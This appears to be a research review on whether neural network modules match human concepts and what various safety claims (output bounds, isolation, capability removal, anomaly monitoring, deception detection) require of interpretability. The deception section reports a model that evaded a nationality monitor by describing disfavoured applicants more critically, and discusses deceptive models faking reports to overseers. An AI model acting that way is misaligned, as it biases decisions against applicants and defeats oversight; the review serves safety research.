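### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, bases his account on what concepts do. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell that Munich and London each have one. A child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

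He says that part of a network represents a learned concept if it becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. These conditions correspond roughly to descriptive and causal match, and both come in degrees. Read literally, they are too easy to meet. The whole network would count as representing addition, because it is active whenever it adds two numbers and deleting it stops the addition. The requirement that little else should change rules this out.

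Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human concepts and others, such as a texture that reliably indicates sweaters but that people don't use. He doubts that single units represent the human ones. Much of the early evidence that they do came from activation maximization, a technique that generates the image that activates a neuron most strongly. These images vary with the starting point, people tend to see what they expect in them, and the images don't show how the neuron affects the network's predictions.

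He is also unconvinced by network dissection, which compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the part that people have marked as, say, a wheel. Researchers divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover, and counted a unit as a detector if the result was above 4%. Even the best examples they showed scored only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units counted as airplane detectors. Removing units reduced performance on the affected class by an average of about 8%, though the reduction was 50% for one class.

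Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little damage. That doesn't follow if the units back each other up, because removing a few may have no effect even if removing all of them would do severe damage. His evidence counts against single units representing human concepts, but it leaves open whether a larger module could.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give reasons not to expect modules to match human concepts by default. Dropout penalizes reliance on individual neurons, which encourages networks to spread information across many of them. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and handle many different tasks, whereas an image classifier only has to choose the right category. This second argument applies less clearly to language models, which learn from human communication and perform many tasks.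 Freiesleben says he would be convinced of a match if a network's units responded to human concepts and removing those units destroyed the concepts' role in its predictions.

### Hard cases

Some labels fit only a module's strongest activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on each of 10 pictures of dogs and 2 on each of 900 pictures of other furry things. The label "dog" fits its strongest activations, but 95% of its total activity comes from the other pictures, and later layers receive that activity too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into five ranges and labels each range separately. It finds many more neurons that respond to unrelated things than studies of the strongest activations did. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that such descriptions, with 15 concepts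 per neuron, are hard to understand, and uses a weighted sum of concepts instead. With either method, a descriptive match holds only for the range of activations that somebody has tested.

A module may also do several unrelated jobs, such as handling negation and the names of weekdays. The label "negation" then describes only some of its activity, so the module only partly matches either concept, and switching it off damages both abilities. Dividing the module more finely may help. Saha and colleagues, for example, found separate subspaces for tasks that shared most of their neurons. But jobs that look unrelated may be a single job that nobody has recognized.

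Other modules fit only a long list of alternatives. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searches for logical formulas that combine up to ten concepts. A longer formula sometimes reveals a simpler idea, as with one neuron that looked like a bullring detector but turned out to respond to fields in general. To find out whether a list stands for a real category, an auditor can test the module on something that isn't on the list. If a module labeled "hammer or saw or drill or axe" also responds to chisels, the list probably stands for "tool". If it responds to no other tools, the list may still be accurate, but it doesn't help predict how the module will respond to new cases. A long list can also result from the search method. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the usual method may miss the best formula.

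The hardest case is a module with a stable role that no existing word describes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that a direction can steer a language model's attention without corresponding to any recognizable token. It may change which positions the model attends to from one point in a text, or make that point more likely to be attended to from later positions. Such a direction could have a precise effect and still match no human concept.

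*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts that people have no word for. Freiesleben notes that "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, so a module could come to match a human concept without any change to the network. But calling the module's concept "X17" would help only if people learned to tell whether a new input was an X17 without running the network. Hewitt and colleagues show that invented words can control the length and variety of a model's responses. People already understand length and variety, so the experiment doesn't show that they can learn a concept that only the machine had.

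### Concepts without names

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified in different contexts. Its examples include "a dog" and "the colour red", but it doesn't require a concept to have a natural human description. On this definition, an attention-directing module could represent a concept without matching any human one.

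Researchers can ask whether a module carries the same information in different contexts before anyone has a word for that information, but it is unclear how they would tell that it is the same. People can judge this for familiar concepts. For example, they know that "bank" means a financial institution in one sentence and the side of a river in another. Nobody can make that judgement for a concept that people don't understand. Nor is it enough that the module is active in each context, because by that standard every module would trivially represent a concept.

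Barez and colleagues define a feature as structure in a network's activity that corresponds to a concept. Its activation must predict the concept's presence or expression and be causally relevant to it. This definition assumes that researchers can identify the concept independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) suggests gathering evidence that doesn't require a name, by changing the same direction in many contexts and comparing the effects on the model. The effects may be similar in every context, vary in a few regular ways, or follow no simple pattern. If they follow no simple pattern, an auditor has little reason to treat the module as a single reusable unit, even if it has a convincing label.

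## What is found when network parts are compared with human categories

Researchers have compared parts of trained networks with several sets of human categories, and the results range from no match to a close one. Two studies of language models used categories from cognitive science and measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. One study got scores near 0, and the other got 0.78. The teams tested different models, but much of the gap is probably because they also examined parts of very different sizes and applied their categories in different ways.

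### Clusters in image classifiers

The easiest human categories to test are the ones an image classifier learns to output, such as "cat" or "truck". Hod and colleagues tested these in 2021 on six networks, ranging from small ones that read handwritten digits to large ones trained on ImageNet. They used four methods to group the neurons, by weights or by correlated activity, and across the whole network or one layer at a time. Each test left out one of the large networks, though not always the same one, so it covered 20 combinations of network and grouping method. They compared each group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

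They first removed each group and measured how far the network's overall accuracy fell. In all 20 combinations, highly damaging groups were more common than chance would predict, but the average effect was larger than for random groups in only 7. The clustering seems to have found some important groups, along with many that mattered no more than random neurons.

If a cluster of neurons handled trucks, removing it should greatly reduce the network's accuracy on trucks but not on cats. The researchers therefore measured the spread, which is the accuracy drop for the worst-hit class minus the drop for the least-hit class. They compared each cluster's spread *x* with the average spread *m* of its random counterparts by computing 2*x*/(*x* + *m*), which equals 1 when *x* and *m* are equal. The average result was below 1 in all 20 combinations, ranging from 0.41 to 0.98. A cluster that scores 0.41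 has about a quarter of the spread of its random counterparts. Removing a cluster therefore generally hurt the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did.

In VGG-16, one of the large networks, removing clusters hurt overall accuracy more than removing random groups did, whichever method had produced the clusters, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes. The unimportance of some clusters therefore does not fully explain the even spread.

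The researchers searched for a single image that would excite a whole group of neurons at once, and on average the clusters scored higher than random groups in 16 of 20 combinations. This suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related features of an image. Nobody named those features, and the output classes were the only human categories in the experiment. A cluster that matched "fur" or "wheel" would have failed the class test, since several classes share each feature. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify what a group of neurons does.

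### Weight matrices and cognitive skills

For a language model, skills are a more natural set of categories than output classes. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) sorted 53 skills from cognitive science into four categories: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 pick the skills each question required. They then examined Llama 2 and two chat versions of it.

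The parts in this study were whole weight matrices, such as one of the matrices a layer uses to direct attention. The researchers call them modules, but they are divisions in the model's design, and nobody had shown that each is a tightly bound unit. For each question set, the researchers pruned the weights that mattered least. A matrix's score was the share of its weights that survived, reduced if pruning had changed the model's accuracy. To measure the link between a skill and a matrix, they multiplied the matrix's score on each question set by the number of questions in the set that required the skill, then added up the results. If 60 questions in a set require planning and a matrix scores 0.8 on that set, the set adds 48 to the link between planning and that matrix.

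The researchers then linked skills that relied on the same matrices and grouped them with the Louvain method. The groups did not match the four categories. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models and every amount of pruning. In a statistical test, a skill's group was independent of its category.

The researchers also linked matrices that served the same skills and grouped the linked matrices. Each group had a distinct mix of skills. This is consistent with the first finding, because a distinct mix can still cut across all four categories. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had used the skills to link the matrices, which made the groups likely to differ in their skills.

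To test whether the groups mattered in practice, the researchers picked question sets whose skills resembled those of a group of matrices and fine-tuned only that group. This changed the weights more than the alternatives did, but accuracy was no better than after fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen matrices. Fine-tuning every matrix worked best. However, each randomly chosen matrix was of the same type as the one it replaced and only one or two layers away, so if neighbouring layers do similar work, this comparison would miss a good deal of specialization.

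The mismatch between skills and categories is also hard to interpret because the score measures how much of a matrix survives pruning, not which weights survive. Suppose pruning with arithmetic questions keeps one half of a matrix and pruning with grammar questions keeps the other half. The matrix gets the same score for both, even though they share none of its weights. Some of the listed skills, such as auditory processing speed and echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound), can also hardly be needed to answer a written multiple-choice question.

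### The neurons that matter most for a task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked at individual neurons and found a much closer match. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain, though many of the tasks have never been used in brain-scanning studies. They used six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept only the tasks that a model could do reasonably well.

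Each question came in two versions with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if its activation changes between the versions and it affects the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

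The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Sorting the tasks by overlap into four clusters reproduced the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

The match could also have come from wording alone, since tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. But grouping the tasks by sentence similarity, as measured by a separate language model, gave an index of only 0.39. The researchers also tested GPT-2, a small older model that handles many of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language tasks separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. Wording therefore seems to explain only part of the match.

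The neurons also had the expected effects. While the model worked on one task, the researchers replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those from the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. Language was the most separate domain. Replacing its neurons' activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. The contrast was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

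These averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Besides removing information, the replacement values push the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, this replacement lowered accuracy by 32.9 points on other formal reasoning tasks, whereas setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2 points, still well above the 0.7 points lost in other domains.

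Even tasks within the same domain mostly use different neurons. An overlap of 12.9% means two tasks share only about 23% of each task's neurons. A model may have neurons that matter much more for physical reasoning than for grammar without having one block of neurons that all physical reasoning depends on.

### Partitions made without human categories

Han and colleagues started with human tasks and looked for the neurons behind them. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead groups neurons by their activity on a collection of texts, without using labels for what the texts are about. Its algorithm sorts all of a model's neurons and the texts into the same number of groups simultaneously, pairing each group of neurons with a group of texts. It adjusts the groups to make the neurons as active as possible on their paired texts, while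 keeping any group from becoming very small.

The researchers applied this to three Qwen2.5 models, with between 5 and 20 modules. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the human label for a text's task, such as coding or translation, using only the average activity of each module on that text. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 82% of the time. This is a loose form of descriptive match, because the classifier combines all 15 numbers and could succeed even if no single module matched any task. With modules from the ordinary k-means algorithm, it was right 79% of the time, which suggests that rather different partitions can carry nearly the same information about human categories.

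Yu and colleagues had language models summarize the texts that activated each module most, and they report that every module had an interpretable function. The names became more specific as the number of modules grew. One model had a single writing module when it was divided into 10 modules, but separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing when it was divided into 20. The choice of texts may have contributed to this result, since the researchers had balanced the collection across known types of task, and a partition that follows differences between texts is likely to find the ones deliberately built into the collection.

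Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They ran language models on a wide range of tasks and clustered features that responded to the tasks in similar ways. In Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, this produced 270 clusters, which they call parcels. The texts that activated a parcel most strongly had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another, compared with 0.433 to the top texts of other parcels. Written descriptions of the parcels helped predict which new texts would activate them, and did so better than descriptions of random clusters.

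However, the researchers chose to use 270 parcels partly because the parcels were easy to describe at that number. They tried numbers from 10 to 300 and scored each on the quality of the clustering, the quality of the descriptions and the lack of duplication. This is a sensible way to make a useful map, but the descriptions' success is therefore not independent evidence that the model divides into describable parts.

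The same study shows that a good name may reveal little about how a module contributes to an error. A parcel labeled "Country Identification" was more active when the model answered falsely on questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, but more active when it answered truthfully on straightforward factual questions. An auditor could not tell from the label whether high activity in this parcel was a bad sign.

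Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, found communities of features with interpretable meanings in two small Gemma 3 models. They took 16,384 transcoder features per layer and linked those that were active together on a million tokens of educational web text. The communities and the most connected features ranged from word fragments to syntax, meaning and word forms. The networks also shared several statistical properties with the human cortex, including modular communities and a few highly connected hubs. These similarities are in the pattern of links, and a network could have them whatever its features represented.

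Features that are active together may not be necessary for the behaviour they accompany. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for groups of transcoder features that control translation into French, German and Spanish. The researchers found groups with a causal effect for only seven words, including "dog", "red" and "learn". For some prompts, they could switch off nearly all the most active features without changing the model's output. They suspect that some of the relevant information was in the part of the model's activity that the transcoder did not reproduce.

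### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts language models are divided into parts by design. Many of their layers contain parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the model is unused for any given token. Despite the name, training doesn't require experts to specialize in subjects such as law or biology, since the router isn't given labels for the subject of each token.

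Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested the idea on three such models with 64 or 128 experts per layer. They used a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, grouped into nine domains, including mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they listed the experts in each layer that received the most weight from the router on average, then compared the lists across domains. The overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token, this means two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts.

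The researchers call these widely used experts a "standing committee". One of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also has two experts that process every token. Designers add such experts to handle common knowledge, hoping that the others will then specialize. The model's other experts still overlapped about as much as experts in the models without this feature. When Wang and colleagues looked more closely at examples, they found that committee members dealt mainly with syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts dealt with knowledge of particular subjects. The committee may therefore match some human categories other than school subjects.

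The way the researchers measured routing may also explain part of the overlap. They generally recorded the router's choice only at the last token of a question. If the questions all end in a similar way, the router may choose similar experts for that token whatever the subject, even if it sends earlier words such as "enzyme" or "plaintiff" to other experts.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to predict when the router would choose each expert, and kept the 20 most useful features for each one. They then had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled a single topic, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random.

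Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert typically serves many unrelated narrow topics. They suggest two reasons why training might produce this arrangement. First, topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, training usually pushes the router to use all the experts about equally, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

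Their test is somewhat biased against the simpler theory. They say that a broad domain such as medicine contains narrower topics such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, so an expert devoted to medicine could have features in several of the 50 clusters and fail to score 1. The figure of 16.6 is also based on the assumption that the clusters are equally large. If they were unequal, random features would fall into fewer of them, and the experts would look closer to random. The experts seem less coherent than a school subject, but the experiment can't show exactly how much less.

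A list can still describe an expert. The researchers wrote a description of each expert from its most predictive features and measured how well a language model could use it to predict when the router would choose that expert. On gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens that the expert most often received. So a description in human terms can partly predict a module's activity even when the module doesn't match any single human concept.

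### Grain size and the choice of categories

Comparing large parts of a network can miss specialization among smaller ones. Suppose every weight matrix contains a few weights for arithmetic and a few for grammar. Comparing whole matrices would show no difference between the two skills, but comparing individual weights would show almost complete separation. Bhandari and colleagues' near-zero scores are compatible with this, as is the finding that experts are mixed while the features that predict their use can be described individually.

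Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they varied the number of neurons while keeping the tasks and categories the same. The overlaps in the table are averages over their six models. The accuracy losses, in percentage points, come from Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
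|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The overlap within a domain is more than five times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% of the neurons would overlap by only about 3%, so chance explains little of the observed 10.2%. The less important neurons are more widely shared, and interventions on larger sets also do more harm outside the intended domain.

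The size of the parts can't explain every mismatch, because small parts sometimes fail to match too. Hod and colleagues found clusters within single layers that were less specific to output classes than random neurons. The choice of categories is a more likely reason for this, since neurons in the middle of an image classifier may respond to textures or shapes that many classes share. Similarly, the most heavily used experts looked unspecialized when Wang and colleagues sorted questions by subject, but more specialized when they looked at syntax and reasoning.

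Finding neurons for a human category does not show that the network is organised by such categories, just as finding every book about birds in a library does not show that the books are shelved by subject. Han and colleagues showed that a model has identifiable neurons for each of their tasks, but not that the model as a whole divides into language, formal, physical and social parts. They also set the clustering algorithm to produce four clusters of tasks, so the number of groups was certain to match the number of human categories.

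The researchers' sets of neurons cover only a small part of each model. Each of the 46 tasks has a set containing 0.1% of the neurons examined, so even if no sets overlapped, together they would contain only 4.6%. At least 95% of the neurons examined are therefore outside every set, and an auditor cannot learn what they do from the close match of 0.78.

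## What different safety claims ask of a module

On the intermediate view, what an auditor has to know about a module depends on the claim. For example, one claim might be "This network never recommends more than 40 milligrams of the drug for a patient under 12." The hospital enters the age as a number and the network returns the dose as a number, so an auditor can check the claim from those two numbers, even if the module doesn't match any of the human concepts in the claim.

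By contrast, to check the claim "No component of this network estimates whether the patient can pay," an auditor must decide what would count as such a component and look for one. This requires establishing whether the concept is present in the network's components.

A claim about images, such as "The classifier never takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign", has no exact specification, because nobody can define a stop sign as a condition on pixels. Researchers usually start instead with photographs that people have labelled as stop signs, and prove the claim for every image that differs only slightly from one of them. The proof doesn't need a "stop sign" module because the people who labelled the photographs supplied the concept, but it covers only images close to those photographs.

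Some safety claims don't depend on a network's modules. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* separates limits that engineers impose from outside, such as cutting off a system's internet access, from limits in the model itself, such as lacking a skill or refusing to use one it has. An auditor can check an internet connection without examining the model's internals. Modules could support at least five kinds of claims about the model itself.

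### A bound on outputs

The simplest safety claim is that some number stays within a limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the general form of the check. The auditor supplies a condition on the inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and a program called a verifier determines whether any permitted input produces an unsafe output. For ReLU networks, the verifier can give an exact answer. To save time, verifiers often calculate a range that is certain to contain the output but may be too wide, so a safe network can fail the check but an unsafe one can't pass it.

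An auditor can apply the same check to a module, but the module's limit usually depends on its inputs from the rest of the network. Engineers record this dependence in an assume-guarantee contract, which *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines as a pair of assumptions about a component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold.

Suppose module A is guaranteed to output a number between 0 and 2 whenever the network's input is between 0 and 1. Module B receives A's output and is guaranteed to shift the final score by at most 0.3 if that output is between 0 and 3. A's output is then always within B's range, so B shifts the score by at most 0.3 for any network input between 0 and 1. If B's guarantee held only for numbers between 0 and 1, the auditor could not use these guarantees to bound the shift, even though each module had passed its own check.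 Both guarantees refer only to numbers, so the auditor doesn't need to label either module with a human concept.

### Isolation

An isolation claim states that a part of the network cannot affect a particular output or decision. Suppose a network scores three options, "approve", "refer" and "refuse", and picks the one with the highest score. An auditor wants to know whether a certain cluster of neurons ever decides the outcome. One proof shows that setting the cluster's activations to zero changes each score by at most 0.3 on every permitted input. Another shows that the highest score leads by more than 0.6 on all of these inputs. Together, the proofs establish that setting the activations to zero never changes which option the network picks on a permitted input.

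On one input, "approve" scores 2.0 and "refer" scores 1.3. In the worst case, removing the cluster lowers "approve" to 1.7 and raises "refer" to 1.6, so "approve" still wins. In general, the top score can fall by at most 0.3 and a rival score can rise by at most 0.3, so the lead shrinks by at most 0.6. The original lead was larger than that, so the decision never changes.

This conclusion holds whatever the cluster represents, because an isolation proof doesn't require a hypothesis about what the cluster does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which researchers split a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and then test it.

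Hadad and colleagues give a formal version. They call the part of the network that remains a circuit, *C*, and fix everything else at constant values α. For a set of inputs *Z* and a tolerance δ, they require that

‖*f*_C(*z* | α) − *f*_G(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* in *Z*

Here *f*_G is the original network and *f*_C is the network with everything outside the circuit held fixed. If the bars stand for the largest difference in any single score, setting δ to 0.3 gives the first condition in the example. To check this condition, the researchers join the two networks at their inputs and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

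An unbroken range of inputs can meet the condition on the lead only if the network makes the same decision throughout. A ReLU network's scores change continuously with its input, so a gradual change from an input it approves to one it refuses must pass through a tie for first place. To cover several decisions, the permitted inputs have to form separate regions, such as small neighbourhoods around known cases. Borderline inputs fall outside the claim. For those, the auditor may still be able to show that the cluster moves no score by more than 0.3, but not that it never changes the decision.

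A stricter demand would be for the cluster to have no effect at all. Computer security has a similar standard, called non-interference, under which changing the secret part of an input must leave the output exactly the same. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking this for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Wurm also considers exact non-interference the wrong standard for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the output will depend on it at least slightly, though usually too little to matter. A tolerance such as 0.3 allows for this small dependence.

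### Average and worst-case evidence

Both conditions in the isolation example have to hold on every permitted input. The normalized cut can't establish that, because it measures the strength of links, not their effects. For example, a module could have internal links with a total strength of 1,000 and a single outgoing link, of weight 1, to an output score. Its contribution to the normalized cut would be 1/2,001, which is close to perfect separation. But if the neuron feeding that link reaches an activation of 50, the module shifts the score by 50.

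Average ablation results can hide a module's effect on rare inputs. Suppose removing a module shifts a score by 0.01 on 9,999 test inputs and by 5 on one other. The average shift is only about 0.0105, yet the module could easily decide the outcome on that one input. The auditor might also never have tested that input, in which case the results would not show the large shift.

Hadad and colleagues measured how often this kind of evidence is misleading. They removed components from image classifiers one by one, as long as the scores stayed within a set tolerance of the original's, to leave a smaller circuit. One version of the method checked the tolerance on sampled inputs, and the other proved it for every input in a small region. Across four sets of images, the circuits from the sampling version stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The circuits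 from the proof version always stayed within it and were only slightly larger. However, on a standard set of small photographs, the proof version took about 50 minutes on average to find a circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for the sampling version, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

For those models, auditors mostly have averages over test inputs. These can support a claim about how often something happens, if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. They give much weaker support to a claim that it never happens, especially if someone is searching for an exception.

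### Removal of a capability

A developer may claim that deleting part of a model has removed a dangerous skill. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, show why passing tests can't prove this. In their setup, a network has the skill on an input if a certain score is above zero. Any finite list of test inputs leaves gaps, and three ReLU neurons can produce a bump that peaks inside one gap and is zero everywhere else. If a tall enough bump is added to the score, every test result stays the same, but the network still has the skill on some inputs in the gap.

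Therefore, no deterministic procedure that checks only outputs, using finitely many tests, can certify that a skill has been removed, even if it chooses each test based on earlier results. The theorem doesn't cover randomly chosen inputs, but random tests can still miss a surviving skill. If the skill survives on one in a million inputs, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time.

The researchers built a two-input network that passed all 40,401 tests on a fine grid, but a verifier then found an input on which the skill still worked. They also looked for such cases in small networks they had trained in the ordinary way, and found three among 160 networks with four or five inputs.

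Proving that a skill has been removed doesn't require the deleted part to match the skill. In one small language-style network, the skill depended on an attention head and three neurons elsewhere, and it survived when the researchers switched off only the attention heads or only the neurons. In another, they found no separable group of components for the skill, so they blocked attention at certain positions and proved how that affected the network's behaviour.

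A network can also lose a skill without ignoring the information that skill used. In one deliberately entangled network, changing the relevant input could move the score by up to 63 before the edit and by up to 10 afterwards, although the score never rose high enough to count as the skill. An auditor needs a separate proof to claim that the network ignores that input.

The proof does require an exact test for the skill. Uddin and colleagues used skills that have one, such as telling whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks. There is no comparable test for "gives useful help with making a nerve agent", and they acknowledge that real harmful capabilities often lack one. In that case the safety claim itself lacks an exact definition of the capability, and labelling the module wouldn't supply it.

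### Notice that processing has changed

An auditor can detect unusual activity in a module without a label for what the module represents, if they have a record of its normal activity. Suppose a module's activity stayed between 0 and 4 on 100,000 test inputs and then reaches 9 in use. The auditor knows that the network is doing something it didn't do in testing, even if nobody can say what.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a type of claim that could use such a detector. The claim is that a system is safe within tested limits, and that it halts, reduces its functions or hands control to a person when it leaves them. Besides a working alarm, the auditor needs evidence that harm is unlikely while the module's activity looks normal, because if the model misbehaved during testing, the record of normal activity would include that misbehaviour. Unusual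 activity may also be harmless, for instance when a user writes in a language that the testers didn't try. A label might help someone investigate an alarm, but the alarm doesn't depend on one. In the paper's review of 112 studies, no more than 10% linked their claims to monitoring in use and to decisions based on it.

### Claims about meaning

The reasoning in the isolation example doesn't apply to the claim that a model isn't deceiving anyone, because nobody can write a condition on the output scores that holds exactly when the model deceives. The scores for "The tests passed" could be identical whether the model is reporting sincerely or deliberately hiding that the tests failed.

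Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a case where the judgement is hard. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it used the summaries to make decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone don't show whether it planned to conceal the bias or simply acquired a habit of writing critically about some applicants.

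One response, looking for deception inside the network, does require a match. To raise an alarm when the model deceives, an auditor needs a module whose activity predicts deception, which is a descriptive match. To stop the deception by deleting the module, the auditor needs a causal match. Either way, someone has to test the module on examples of deception and honesty, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may just be playing a role. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so its false statement is sincere.

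There may be no module to find. A chess program can regularly play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without any component that represents them. It finds each one by searching for good moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work in quite this way. But because a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause, an auditor's failure to find a deception module would be weak evidence that the model doesn't deceive.

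Auditors can also test for deception without examining a model's internals, for example by changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and seeing whether its statements change to suit. Or they can replace the claim with a narrower one, such as "Whenever the model reports that the tests passed, the log shows that they passed." Checking this requires only the report and the log, but it counts honest mistakes as failures and misses a model that misleads people with true statements. Smith and colleagues think such substitutes are useful but probably not enough.

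The usual reason for looking inside a model anyway is that a capable deceptive model could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but would find it harder to fake its internal processing. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* calls this reasoning "simple and compelling", though its author no longer believes that studying a model's internals is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, let alone the only one.

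### Interfaces instead of names

*Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that auditors should focus more on what passes between modules than on what each module is. It gives the example of a customer ordering a sculpture from an artist. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can number them, as long as each number always means the same sculpture. If there are too many to number, they need a format with separate entries for details such as the number of figures and the expression on each. The essay predicts that specialised modules in a network will develop consistent formats for the same reason. Anyone who worked out a format could then read every message sent in it, and changing a message should have fewer side effects than changing weights.

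This depends on the network having clear boundaries between modules. In reply to the essay, a programmer wrote that working software often lacks them, and pointed to a function in the database program MySQL that has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Another commenter noted that the function's comments divide it into five phases, so it may be more modular than it looks. It is similarly unclear whether trained networks have such boundaries, since most of the link strength in the measured clusters led to other parts of the network.

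Even with clear boundaries, how much an auditor needs to know about an interface depends on the claim. For a bound or an isolation claim, the auditor only needs to know the range of numbers that can cross, as in the contract between modules A and B. To read a model's plans from the messages between its modules, the auditor has to know what the messages mean. One commenter on the essay argued that people can understand a description of a network only if it uses human concepts, so the information at the interfaces would have to be describable in those terms. If so, the interface view still requires a match with human concepts, but in the messages rather than the modules.

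Engineers face a similar problem when they connect a neural network to other software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) singles out the conversion of information from one form to another as critical to verify. If a vision network reports a distance in feet and the braking software reads it as metres, the car can stop too late even though both stay within their numerical limits.

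| Claim | What the auditor must know about the module | Is a match needed? |
|---|---|---|
| An output stays within a limit | The range of the module's output on all permitted inputs, and how far the rest of the network can amplify it | No |
| The module cannot change a decision | The most that removing it can change each score, and the smallest lead, over all permitted inputs | No |
| The network has lost a capability | That without the module the network fails an exact test for the capability on all permitted inputs | No, but the capability needs an exact definition |
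| Internal processing has changed | Its normal activity under known conditions | Not to raise an alarm, though a label may help explain one |
| The model is not deceiving anyone | Whether its activity tracks deception, or whether the model uses it to deceive | Yes, unless tests of behaviour or a narrower claim will do |

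## The argument that modules must be understood in human terms first

On the strictest view of auditing, a module that nobody can describe in human terms is useless as evidence of safety. The argument for this view below is reconstructed from claims in several sources, none of which contains the whole argument. It concerns cross-cutting modules, which group things that people put in different categories and separate things that people put together.

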